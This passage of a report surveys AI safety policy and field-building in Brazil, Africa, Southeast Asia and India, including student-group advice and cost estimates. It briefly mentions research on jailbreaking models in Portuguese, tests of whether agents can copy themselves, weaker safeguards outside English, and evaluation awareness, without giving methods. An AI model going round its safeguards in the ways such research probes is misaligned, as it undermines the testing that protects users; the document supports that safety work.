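The Brazilian Senate approved PL 2338, a general AI bill, in 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies has not yet voted on it. Like the European Union's AI Act, the bill sets stricter duties for riskier uses. Exame's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338)* (2026) contrasts a tool that sorts internal documents with one that selects job applicants or approves loans. Companies using high-risk systems might have to assess the effects in advance and explain how a system reached a decision.

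The bill also covers general-purpose models, requires reports of serious incidents and bans autonomous weapons. According to the regional survey, the bill has no provision on loss of control and would not create a safety institute.

Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, promised in May 2026 that deputies would vote on AI regulation that year, and he expected the committee's report on 9 June (TNOnline, *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*). On that date the report was unfinished, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate before the vote (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*).

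The delay continued after the elections. The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reports that on 5 November the committee was still waiting for an opinion from Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the bill, and had set no date for a vote. Six days later, Ribeiro told a conference in Brasília that leaders of large AI companies were worried about "o risco de perda de controle", the risk of losing control (Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026)). He proposed no specific rule for this. In December the Chamber passed a bill on competition in digital markets, which is separate from PL 2338.

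Deputies disagree about parts of the Senate's text, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso*. They have about 40 related bills to consider alongside it. One of them, PL 762/2026, focuses on sectors where an AI error could endanger lives, rights or essential services.

Under the constitution, any change by the Chamber sends the bill back to the Senate. If deputies make other changes, they could also add a safety institute without requiring an extra stage, though the Senate would still have to accept it. They will lose that chance if they approve the Senate's version to save time. Most of the Senate's text would take effect 730 days after publication, so even a law published in early 2027 would not fully apply until 2029.

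### Joining, building or adapting

The regional survey describes three strategies for Latin Americans who want to work on AI safety. They can join institutions in the North, build their own models and laboratories, or adapt Northern methods to the region's needs. The survey favours adaptation and compares it to *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, the idea of Brazilian modernists in the 1920s that artists should digest foreign influences and make something new.

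Joining existing organisations has produced the clearest results for individuals. BAISH members have obtained jobs and fellowships, and a newcomer can apply for a place abroad without waiting for a local laboratory to open. This approach does less for the next group of students, who still need teachers and supervisors. Some members may still live in Buenos Aires and be able to help, but BAISH does not say where its members work.

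Building has the weakest record so far, at least for safety. The region's most prominent project of this kind is the LatamGPT language model, coordinated by CENIA, a Chilean research centre. The survey found no systematic safety evaluation of it. Its developers could let local researchers test the model before each release. The Brazilian institute is still a proposal. However, these cases are poor evidence that building cannot work, because nobody has yet given a Latin American safety laboratory a long-term budget.

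MiJaBench is the best case for adaptation. It applies a standard method, automated jailbreaking, to Brazilian material and exposes a weakness that also appears in English. PL 2338 shows how adaptation can fall short. Its drafters borrowed Europe's system of risk levels and added rules of their own, but left out the testing capacity Brazil would need to check a frontier model for itself.

In practice, the strategies overlap. BAISH teaches BlueDot Impact's courses, relies mainly on international funders and publishes with researchers abroad, but its workshop also trains people who could staff a local laboratory. The survey's author suggests a Spanish version of MiJaBench, which could be a suitable first project for the region's groups to share. The team in Goiás has already released its data and code. The harder part would be collecting hateful statements that reflect how people in Mexico,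 Peru or Argentina write, since translating the Brazilian set would lose the benchmark's main strength.

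## Africa and Southeast Asia: institutes, training programmes and networks

Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024 without an institute of its own. Elsewhere in Africa, too, universities and charities started safety work before any government set up a body to test AI models. Southeast Asia has one well-funded government institute, in Singapore, and the region's leaders agreed in 2025 to create a regional network.

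### ILINA and research on catastrophic risk

The ILINA Program looks for talented people across Africa and trains them to work on problems it considers large and neglected. By spring 2024 it had run a seminar and a fellowship for two years, according to ILINA (2024). That year's 12-week seminar was for undergraduates, who could attend in Nairobi or online. ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is a doctoral student at Cambridge (LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*).

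ILINA's research fellowship concentrates on AI safety in the narrow sense. For 2025, it sought projects on preventing large biological attacks that use advanced AI, and on how existing law could help prevent a catastrophe (ILINA, 2025). It also asked how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks, and what those governments could do to influence AI development. For the ILINA 5.0 round, it invited work that turns test results and data on AI's effects in Africa into advice for policymakers.

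ILINA needs more money for stipends. *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, an undated appeal on Manifund, proposed to pay each junior fellow $12,000 and cover some travel. The appeal was still $79,950 short of its goal, a sum that would pay six stipends. BERI, an American charity, receives donations for ILINA as its "fiscal sponsor", which spares a small group from having to set up its own charity.

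Former participants have joined a research fellowship at GovAI, a British institute, and the AI Futures Fellowship, the Mexican programme that later closed. Others left the field. Elvis Cosmos, a 2023 fellow, now works on space policy (ASLI's *The Crew*), and at least one participant went on to a training programme in animal advocacy. ILINA has named these destinations but has not given the share of alumni who work on AI safety.

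### AI Safety South Africa

AI Safety South Africa (AISSA), a non-profit in Cape Town, trains people and tests models. According to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, it has run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. The page lists an executive director, Leo Hyams, and two other staff who run operations and events. AISSA has an American host, Ashgro (*AI Safety South Africa*).

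Its funding includes $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general costs and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute for research on evaluating AI systems. The British grant is one way for a small group in the South to get paid for work a government institute needs. Hyams had already led a team that completed four paid tasks for the same institute. He was also the lead author of a paper on predicting how AI systems perform on long tasks, which he presented at a 2025 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

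At an event later that year, one member of the community spoke about cheaper ways to test whether AI agents can copy themselves and adapt without human help. Only 15 people attended, according to AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks* (2025), but such testing is dangerous-capability research, which no Indian university is known to do.

AISSA's largest documented programme is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran for three months in early 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with people and with each other. Each place cost an estimated $20,500, including 46 per cent for the fellow's stipend, or roughly $3,100 a month. That is five times what the Buenos Aires hub's part-time scholarship pays. AISSA had money for six fellows when it appealed for donations and eventually took ten, which would cost $205,000 at the estimated rate.

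The fellows worked with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that one pair built Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views when deliberating on their behalf. Another fellow, Omer Abead, designed a benchmark that tests whether agents share private information with other agents at the right times.

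The organisers wanted to give Africans a route into research and to attract researchers who have trouble getting British or American visas. Both aims must be met with the same few places. The fellows came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are in Africa, and the foundation does not say how many came from each.

AISSA says it has supported at least ten people in deciding to move into AI safety careers. They include a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, a fellow of the MATS programme and people who have published papers at two leading conferences. These claims, like the Buenos Aires hub's figures, come from a fundraising appeal.

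### The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security

The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a 13-person research organisation, launched the African Hub on 28 September 2025. The hub has a three-year plan for research, training and policy work, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025).

The British and Canadian governments pay for the Hub through AI for Development, a programme that supports 13 such laboratories. The programme is worth £63.6 million, including the Canadian share, and runs until March 2029, according to *AI for Development* (2025), a review by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO. The Hub's own budget does not appear to be public.

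The Hub could offer training that short courses don't, because it is part of a university that awards degrees. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists 15 honours places, four master's places and one doctoral place. An honours degree in South Africa is usually a year of study after a first degree, and one of the two planned honours courses is in technical AI safety. A student could go from a first course to a doctorate at the Hub, though a single doctoral place will not produce many future supervisors. The Hub also plans red-teaming workshops and a quarterly hackathon.

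Jonathan Shock, a mathematician who leads the Hub with Rachel Adams of the Global Center, told the launch audience that existential risks were important but had taken up much of the field's attention. He wanted urgent work on election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs. In the Hub's main current project, researchers meet community organisations to compile a register of harms that AI causes to women and girls (Global Center on AI Governance, *Annual Report 2025/2026*, 2026).

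Cape Town therefore has one group that works mainly on advanced AI and another that works mainly on present harms, and they cooperate. Shock's UCT AI Initiative helped run the cooperative AI fellowship, and AISSA expected the fellows' research to inform the Hub. This overlap saves money, but it also makes the community dependent on a few people. The Global Center has worked with Google and Meta on other projects, so the Hub would need to guard against a conflict of interest if it tested those companies' models.

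### The 2025 African safety agenda

Just before the Hub opened, many of the people behind it published a plan for the whole continent. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, sorted Africa's risks into the three groups that the International AI Safety Report uses:

- **Malicious use.** The examples include police use of face recognition in Uganda and an attempt to influence Ghana's presidential election with comments written by ChatGPT. OpenAI found the accounts and banned them.
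- **Malfunction.** Systems trained on foreign data can fail in African settings. Automated moderation on Meta's platforms, for example, missed hate speech during the war in Tigray, Ethiopia.
- **Systemic risks.** Automation could remove jobs in call centres and other outsourced services, which bring Ghana about $200 million. Data centres need water that some countries lack.

The 25 authors include Abungu, Shock and Adams. They define safety to include existential risks, but most of their examples are of present harms. Their proposed warning system would look for fake content and mass manipulation of opinion. None of their five main proposals is a programme on AI-assisted biological weapons.

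Their most quoted figure is that only 11 of 41 African countries (26.8 per cent) showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. It needs care because the data come from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers stopped collecting evidence for the edition they used in November 2023, before the African Union adopted its AI strategy. The count is also generous in one respect, since a country could qualify through a charity's work alone.

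| Proposal in the 2025 agenda | What exists so far |
|---|---|
| Base AI policy on human rights and protect the most vulnerable | An African Union strategy, which member states have to turn into law |
| Set up an African AI safety institute | The Hub does some of the proposed research but is not a government testing body |
| Teach the public about AI | A free online course from the Global Center, with over 1,000 registrations |
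| Build an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 languages | No working system known |
| Hold a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security | No forum known |

The education proposal has made the most visible progress, perhaps because a small organisation can carry it out without a government. The Global Center planned its course for 200 people and expanded it when more people wanted to take it. The need is much larger still, since about two-thirds of the 3,095 South Africans in a national survey had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means.

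The testing proposals are more expensive. Segun and colleagues report that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard to run large automated tests of frontier models. At a February 2026 panel, Shock announced an African Compute Initiative at UCT that would share processors with researchers at other African universities (Digital Watch, *Toward Collective Action*, 2026), though it would not give them access to unreleased models.

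### What stands behind Kenya's seat

Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy for technology, represented Kenya when the network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* lists nine other members, including Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United States. Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that every member except Kenya had an institute, but Australia did not announce its own until November of that year.

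Kenya appears to hold the seat without an institute of its own. The closest equivalents are the information ministry, which leads the national AI strategy (OECD, *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030*, 2026), and the government's ICT Security Directorate. An official from the directorate spoke for the government when researchers presented the International AI Safety Report at a Kenyan university in September 2026. Neither body is known to have a team that tests frontier models.

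Kenya's national AI policy is also unfinished. iAfrica reported that a committee that included AI safety experts had aimed to complete it by June 2026. In September, The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* still described the country as moving towards a policy.

Segun and colleagues found that Kenya was the only African country with safety activity in all three categories they checked: government policy, government action and work outside government. The policy they cite is a digital master plan that calls for a later AI plan to make systems safe. The master plan shows that officials were interested in AI safety, but it is weak evidence that they could test AI systems.

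The lack of technical staff matters more now because the network has narrowed its work. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute's interim director said it would help partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI", according to Britain's technology department, DSIT. An envoy can argue for African priorities at the network's meetings, but designing and running the tests requires technical staff.

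Kenya could recruit some of these people locally. Microsoft, Google and IBM have research laboratories in Nairobi, and ILINA has trained policy researchers there. Paying them is a problem. The International Science Council's *Kenya AI* (2026) reports that most money for AI research in the country comes from foreign governments and multinational companies. The National Research Fund, the main local public source, opened a call for AI projects in 2025.

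Kenya holds the seat despite having no institute. In February 2026, Thigo said Kenya was the only member from the Global South, which implies that India was still not a member, even though its institute had been announced a year earlier.

### Does Singapore add capacity in its neighbours?

Singapore is a high-income country, so it falls outside the Global South as defined here. In 2024 its government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI safety institute. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million (about US$36 million), many times what African groups have raised.

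In 2025 the institute led a joint test with other members of the international network, including Kenya, of whether two AI models stayed safe in ten languages. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts about subjects such as privacy and violent crime into languages that included Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. They found that the models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still had to check the scores that another AI model gave.

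This exercise helped Kenya more directly than it helped Singapore's neighbours. Malaysian and Indonesian researchers can learn from the results because Malay is Malaysia's national language and is close to Indonesian. But no Southeast Asian government besides Singapore's took part, so officials elsewhere in the region gained no practice in running such a test.

An earlier exercise did more to involve the region. In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator invited people from nine Asian countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, to test four language models for cultural bias. Participants learned to attack a model in their own languages and could teach others at home. But a single exercise does not create jobs in which they can keep using this skill.

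Community programmes can train people for longer but have much less money. WhiteBox Research in Manila, for example, has taught interpretability to students and young professionals in the Philippines since 2024. Its fellows can study open-weight models on modest equipment. Unlike Singapore's institute, a donor-funded group cannot represent its country in joint government tests, and ministers are not obliged to read its results.

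The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) may eventually connect the two. On 26 October 2025, its leaders agreed to set up an AI Safety Network (ASEAN, 2025). Members are to share knowledge, coordinate research and help each other develop safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The leaders left their digital ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would pay for it.

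ASEAN's secretary-general had expected the ASEAN AI Safety Network to start by early 2026 (Kao (2025), *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*). In January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister announced that the network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star (2026), *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*). The government had earlier said Malaysia would host a permanent secretariat, with companies, universities and foreign governments as partners (MyDIGITAL, *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*). It is unclear how many staff the secretariat has or whether any of them test models. If the network opened Singapore's joint tests to officials from Jakarta or Hanoi, it would add more capacity than another set of shared principles would.

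### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Five organisations launched a network across continents at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. They were Digital Futures Lab and CeRAI from India, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio from Brazil, and International Innovation Corps, a development organisation that works in India. Digital Futures Lab's founder, Urvashi Aneja, argued that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Charities and researchers close to where people use AI could find problems that laboratory tests miss.

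The Global Center describes the network's 15 members as coming from Africa, India and Latin America, but Khazanah Research Institute is Malaysian, and the Collective Intelligence Project, ROOST and Cognizant's AI laboratory are American. Northern members can bring money and technical skills, though the network's claim to speak for the South would weaken if they began to set its priorities.

Aneja announced five projects for the first year (Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026)):

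- Benchmarks in several languages, with the Indian organisation Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project.
- A classification of harms to women, with the Global Center and the Indian group GxD Hub, to improve incident reports.
- Guidelines for governments that buy AI.
- Better evaluation methods, with ITS Rio, starting with effects on jobs.
- Tests of whether AI tools give doctors and other health workers what they need.

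All five concern safety in the broad sense, and none has the stated aim of testing for dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

The health project shows why testers need local knowledge. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation told the launch audience that a phrase meaning a pregnant woman's waters have broken can be translated literally into English as "thrown away water". An AI system given that translation could miss an emergency. A tester would have to know both the expression and what a midwife should do next.

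The procurement guidelines may have the quickest effect, because governments could use them without waiting for a new law. Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant complained at the launch that companies face "no penalty" for being unsafe. A health ministry could impose such a penalty by refusing to buy a system that fails the network's tests.

The Global Center's account of the network gives no budget and ends at the launch, so it is unclear whether the projects have enough money or have produced results since. The gender project had a head start because the African Hub was already compiling a register of similar harms. Sharing one register would be efficient, but counting it as an output of both the project and the hub would exaggerate what they have done.

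Balaraman Ravindran of CeRAI worried at the launch about how many networks were starting at once, and asked them to coordinate instead of competing. The Global Center helps lead both the African Hub and this network, and is also the secretariat for a group of policymakers from seven African and Asian countries. A six-person team in Nigeria hopes to found another network, of African safety hubs (ASH Nigeria's *Young African researchers working on AI*). Each new network requires meetings, reports and funding applications, often from people who would otherwise do the research.

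### One regional institute or many national ones

Before the Paris summit in February 2025, youth activists from Encode, formerly Encode Justice, called for AI safety institutes in the Global South. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, asked Northern governments to help fund and staff them. It proposed a feasibility study within six months, detailed plans and funding proposals within a year, and the first groundwork within two years. Under the proposal, existing institutes would adapt their safety procedures to local conditions, host fellows and agree on how to help in an emergency.

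Podar and colleagues do not settle whether each country needs its own institute. A shared institute has a strong advantage in staffing. If each of Africa's 54 countries hired ten testers, they would need 540 people, nearly as many as the 620 technical safety researchers in the 2025 worldwide headcount. A continental team of 40 would be much easier to recruit, and it could afford a secure laboratory and several experienced supervisors, which most national teams could not.

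A single institute could also negotiate with developers on behalf of a larger market. A company may ignore a request from Malawi but find it harder to ignore one from the African Union. The company might also prefer to share an unreleased model with one secure team instead of dozens. Governments would have to let the institute act for them, though. Thigo's frustration at the February panel, where he told African countries to "stop competing", suggests they may not.

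Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and no central office could employ speakers of them all. Masakhane's language hub, a member of the Global South Network, works on 50. But dividing the work by country would duplicate effort, since Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could share a Kiswahili test. An institute could design the testing method once and pay universities in each region to write and check the prompts.

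National bodies have better access to their own governments than a regional institute would. They can see confidential incident reports, advise on purchases and call the official responsible. A regional institute would need permission from each state and could not force ministries to act on its findings. Abungu, Joanna Wiaterek and Chinasa Okolo have proposed a smaller step, a regional safety taskforce under the African AI Council. It could start without a laboratory, but it would have the same difficulty getting governments to follow its advice.

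The most practical design would combine a shared testing team with two or three officials in each participating government. The officials would choose which systems to test, explain how people use them and take the results to ministers. Countries as large as India or Nigeria could justify a full institute as well, but most would get more from sharing a good laboratory than from running a small one. Kenya could try the arrangement first by giving Thigo's office a few technical staff and asking the Cape Town groups to run tests with them.

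## How a student group can be built and kept going

Students can start an AI safety group with a room, a reading list and a few hours a week. Keeping it going is harder because the founders graduate, which may be why there is no sign of a second round of the IIT Delhi fellowship. Founders who want their group to last need one or two co-organisers, a regular reading group, a supervised project, a professor's backing, mentors outside the university and people ready to take over.

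Most of the evidence about these steps comes from organisers describing their own groups, usually in the United States, Canada or Britain. These organisers know the details well but rarely compared their members with similar students who did not join.

### What organisers in India have observed

Organisers in India's effective altruism community have published the most relevant account for Indian students. It draws on a year of full-time community building, two conferences (in 2023 and 2025) and more than 300 one-to-one conversations, mostly with people aged 18 to 35. The account is a set of personal observations, and the organisers say they may be wrong about some of them.

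The organisers found that people often need someone senior to trust them early by giving them a first opportunity or a serious volunteer role. Many want to take part but doubt their ability or cannot see what difference they would make. The organisers suggest starting them on small projects with quick feedback, then moving them to longer ones. Indians miss opportunities because of weak research training, so an early project can also teach a skill they need.

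Slow progress is harder to bear for the many people of this age who expect to support retired parents or younger siblings, because each year without a conventional job costs them more. The organisers think it takes at least two years to achieve something even "mildly successful", and advise anyone choosing such unconventional work to have enough money for that long. Few people with family obligations can follow that advice after graduating, which is a good reason to start a group on campus while still studying.

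### Find two or three organisers

With three organisers, one can lead discussions, another can handle rooms and messages, and the third can fill in during exams. The founders may have to look beyond their friends for these people. Lucy and Josh did this at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Canada, as they describe in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. They asked around at events, at the campus effective altruism club and in online chat groups, and formed a team of four before the launch. More than 50 people came to the launch. Three of them offered to help, and two later joined the core team.

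A group is fragile if one reluctant person runs it. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, an Oxford organiser describes taking over while already busy because nobody else seemed likely to. Other members did excellent work on projects they liked, but the organiser hesitated to assign dull jobs, such as putting up posters, and ended up doing many of them. A new team can avoid this by sharing out those jobs at its first meeting.

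The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a student group at a public university in Atlanta, gives prospective organisers a two-week trial with real tasks. The group uses the trial to learn how quickly they respond, whether they work well with others and whether they will put in the hours. It then pairs each newcomer with an experienced organiser for short, regular conversations. A three-person team in India could not be as selective, but it could ask a volunteer to book a room and publicise one meeting before making that person a leader.

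### Run one reading group

The cheapest format is a weekly two-hour meeting for about seven weeks, with the reading done in the room. When organisers voted on what had worked in their groups for *AI Safety University Organizing* (2024), nine agreed that participants should read during sessions and two disagreed. Students often skip reading at home, and a discussion works better when everyone has just read the same text. At UBC, participants read silently for an hour and then talked for an hour over a free dinner.

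Dropouts are the most common problem. In 2025–26, Georgia Tech's technical groups kept about half their members, while its policy groups kept 85 per cent. The organisers think five or six is the best size for a discussion, so they recommend starting with 10 to 12 people in a technical group and six to eight in a policy group. The IIT Delhi fellowship planned three to four hours of reading a week at home, which may have been too much for some students.

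Food seems to help people stay, and it need not cost much. Assuming a simple meal costs ₹200, feeding eight people once a week for seven weeks would cost ₹11,200, or about $130 at ₹87 to the dollar. The founders of UBC's group found department newsletters far more effective for publicity than anything else they tried. Stalls at club fairs collected about 100 names but took a long time and often missed the most promising students.

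One good reading group is enough for the first semester. Early success can tempt organisers to add talks, socials and a second course, but both the UBC founders and the Oxford organiser regretted taking on too much.

### Add a supervised project

A project needs a small question, a deadline and someone who will check the work. Student groups have a poor record with projects. Georgia Tech's organisers came up with ideas, put members into teams and supervised six projects themselves. They expect only two to produce something publishable, and both took much longer than planned. Members and supervisors blamed a lack of time. The organisers also noticed that members could easily join a project and then do little work on it.

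Projects went worse at UBC, where nobody completed an optional project during the mid-term break and only two people came to a short hackathon in the week before final exams. The founders concluded that they should have made the project a compulsory part of the course and told applicants so from the start. Organisers elsewhere disagree about whether projects are a good next step after an introductory course. In the 2024 vote, seven thought they generally were and five did not.

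Responses to public consultations have worked better. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv report that about 12 members of the Georgia Tech group spent roughly three weeks answering two US government requests for comments on AI policy. This was the group's first project to include public policy students and faculty directly, and it led to a permanent working group. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* recommends answering only one to three questions in such a response and suggests that a professor might supervise.

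Indian students could do the same with the consultation paper on an AI law that MeitY promised in October 2026. A technical team could rerun the BITS Pilani experiment on evaluation awareness, using the published code and a newer model. Either project would give members a result within a few months without requiring the group to invent a research programme.

### Secure a faculty sponsor

A faculty sponsor can book rooms, forward announcements to a whole department and reassure students that the group is serious. The sponsor could be a statistician or a law professor and does not have to be an alignment researcher. A public university may also be able to receive a foreign grant that a student club cannot.

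A faculty member helped the Buenos Aires hub early on by sending e-mails on its behalf, vouching for it and attending most sessions. UBC's founders looked for similar support by going to networking events and writing to a few professors, but they had little time for this and found few professors whose interests clearly matched theirs. They had also decided against registering as an official club because of the paperwork, and then struggled all year to find rooms.

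A student group can win professors' support by persisting. Yixiong and Parv wrote after the 2024–25 academic year that Georgia Tech's group had long struggled to offer research projects, partly because no professors were actively interested in AI safety. The next year, the organisers met about eight new professors individually. They say this led to several research projects, a free room and verbal promises from at least six professors to contribute to an AI safety research centre. The dean of the computing college also gave the centre a go-ahead. The group was about four years old by then, so a new Indian group's first few meetings are unlikely to achieve as much.

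A second sponsor would protect the group if the first moves away or becomes too busy. Organisers should also explain at the start that they want to study catastrophic risks, so that a professor who prefers responsible AI is not surprised later.

### Connect members to outside mentors

Few Indian campuses have anyone who can supervise alignment research, so members need advisers elsewhere. Kairos's SPAR programme is the obvious place to look, but competition for places has grown sharply. *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* (Covarrubias, 2026) reports 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people, or roughly one for every 12 applications.

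Giving members a link to SPAR is not enough. Georgia Tech's organisers asked members to read SPAR's project list, choose some mentors and spend a week or two testing an idea, and offered to help them contact mentors. No member pursued a project independently.

An organiser at the University of Chicago, commenting on Yixiong and Parv's account, described a system that uses less of an expert's time. Experienced students manage the research, and an outside mentor gives occasional advice. The system gives beginners who are unlikely to get into SPAR their first research experience. Yixiong and Parv replied that almost all the new undergraduates who want to do research with their group already have some research exposure. So the Chicago system may suit India better than it suits Atlanta, given what the Indian organisers say about research training.

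Indian researchers abroad are natural candidates for outside mentors. A group could ask a mentor to comment on a two-page plan and then on the results. This might take only a few hours a semester, and such a specific request is easier to accept than an open-ended one.

Members also need conversations about their own plans. The leaders of Georgia Tech's group have about four one-to-one meetings with new people each week, and consider them the most neglected tool student groups have. In their best example, an organiser recruited a fellow student over dinner, who later completed a fellowship and became chief of staff at METR, which tests advanced AI models. The organisers chose this example because it went well, so it does not show how often such meetings change a career.

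### Train successors

The Oxford group recruited strong technical students who wanted to do research. When it needed new leaders, most members thought research was more interesting and higher-status than organising. The handover to the next leader went well, but the departing organiser attributed this to luck and wished the search had begun a year earlier. UBC was also short of leaders, and only one participant from its first course wanted to lead a discussion group the following term.

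Small differences in how often leadership handovers succeed compound over time. If a group changes leaders every year and each handover has a 70% chance of succeeding, the group has a 24% chance of surviving four handovers. If each handover has a 90% chance, that rises to 66%. The 70% and 90% figures are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured the real rates.

Training two possible successors could bring most of the improvement. If each has a 0.7 chance of being willing and able to take over, and the two chances are independent, at least one will be available with probability 0.91 (1 − 0.3²). In practice, the same exams or recruitment season could make both unavailable. Another option is to choose leaders who can stay for two years. The group would then need only two handovers in four years, and even if each had only a 0.7 chance of succeeding, the group would survive with probability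 0.49.

This favours recruiting second-year undergraduates and doctoral students as organisers. They will also need written instructions. Yixiong and Parv recommend guides for every repeated task and a directory of contacts, and UBC's founders suggest that all team members document their roles before the academic year ends. An Indian group should keep its passwords, mailing list and web page in shared accounts, so that it does not lose access to them when the founder leaves.

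### What an Indian group can copy from Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech's group has had unusually good results. A student founded it in 2022, and by April 2026 it had a ten-member board and had published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years, according to Georgia Tech. More than 15 members got paid fellowships or full-time jobs in the year to mid-2026.

Its introductory courses took in 169 people in 2025–26, from 359 applications. That is about 11 participants for each person placed, but some of those placed probably joined in earlier years, so this is not the share of participants who found a position. Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20 per cent of participants become engaged members, although more than 90 per cent of organisers and engaged members started in the courses. About 40 people joined the group's self-study groups for ARENA, a demanding programming course in safety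 research, and only two still work with the group. The organisers have replaced the self-study groups with workshops of two to three hours.

Some of Georgia Tech's advantages would be hard to reproduce in India.

| At Georgia Tech | For a new group in India |
|---|---|
| 75 of the 169 course places were online, and 27 went to non-students | Easy to copy, and useful to students at colleges without a group |
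| Several faculty advisers and a free room | Possible, though few professors work on alignment |
| Trips to a conference in Berkeley and to policymakers in Washington | Visits to researchers in Bengaluru or officials in New Delhi would be cheaper |
| Former members at Anthropic, RAND and METR | No comparable network yet, so members must write to strangers |
| A city with few competing safety groups but many American employers within reach | Few safety jobs in the country |

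The Indian organisers recommend visiting working organisations, which they say inspires people in a way that talks do not. Seeing someone do the job may also make the career easier for a student to explain at home.

### What Kairos offers

Kairos supports student groups through its Pathfinder Fellowship. According to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, a new group gets $500 to start and later funding based on a budget. Its organisers also get regular calls with an experienced mentor. Most of the advice they receive, such as how to run a first meeting, should apply anywhere.

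The fellowship accepts student organisers from around the world. Its autumn 2025 round had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos, and the programme now supports more than 100 organisers a semester. The deadline for autumn 2026 was 28 July, and Kairos estimates in *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026) that the application takes about an hour. An organiser at FGV in Brazil, quoted in Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, believes his group would not exist without the programme, although a testimonial on the funder's own page is weak evidence.

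The payment system may be the hardest part to use in India. Groups without legal status spend the money with a payment card that has a spending limit, provided through BERI, the American charity that also handles ILINA's donations. The card is meant to simplify organisers' taxes, but an Indian group would need advice on whether using it complies with the law on foreign donations. Even without the card, the group could ask for the mentoring and raise money for meals locally.

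Kairos has $50 million in new funding from Coefficient Giving to cover all its programmes for two years. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records an earlier grant of $886,285 for its work with student groups. Covarrubias says Kairos wants to pay regional organisers who would each serve several groups. An organiser based in India could keep contacts and documents when student leaders change, which might do more to help groups survive than larger budgets. Kairos has not announced an organiser for India, and a commenter on its plans worried that it was starting too many things at once.

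*Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin, 2026) describes a related project that looks for students who might found groups. It began with the United States, where only 37 of the top 100 universities have an AI safety group. The team accepts referrals from other countries and expects to expand, so an Indian student could already ask the team for an introduction.

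### What does a career move cost?

The Indian organisers suggest a benchmark for community building to beat: $10,000 for each person helped into high-impact work. Their example is a 250-person event that costs $100,000 and helps ten people make that move. The figures are illustrative, not measured results from an event.

The unfunded online course that AI Safety India proposed can serve as a comparison. It would cost $6,710 with volunteers or $34,210 with paid staff. The table assumes that 100 people start and half finish, matching the retention rate in Georgia Tech's technical groups. The shares of finishers who change careers are illustrative.

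| Finishers who make a career move | Number of moves | Cost per move with volunteers | Cost per move with paid staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | $6,710 | $34,210 |
| 5% | 2.5 | $2,684 | $13,684 |
| 10% | 5 | $1,342 | $6,842 |

To match the benchmark, the volunteer course would need 1.3 per cent of its finishers to change careers and the paid course would need 6.8 per cent. The volunteer course looks cheaper mainly because the budget leaves out the teachers' time, which they would give unpaid. An overworked volunteer may not run the course again.

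About seven of the roughly 50 people (14 per cent) who took part in UBC's programmes now work in AI safety. The rates in the table therefore look possible, but the group's founders think it contributed to only some of those decisions. If half the moves would have happened anyway, the cost of each additional one doubles. The cost also depends on the kind of move counted. A commenter on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* used a figure of about $30,000 for each new researcher, which is a harder result to achieve than a career change.

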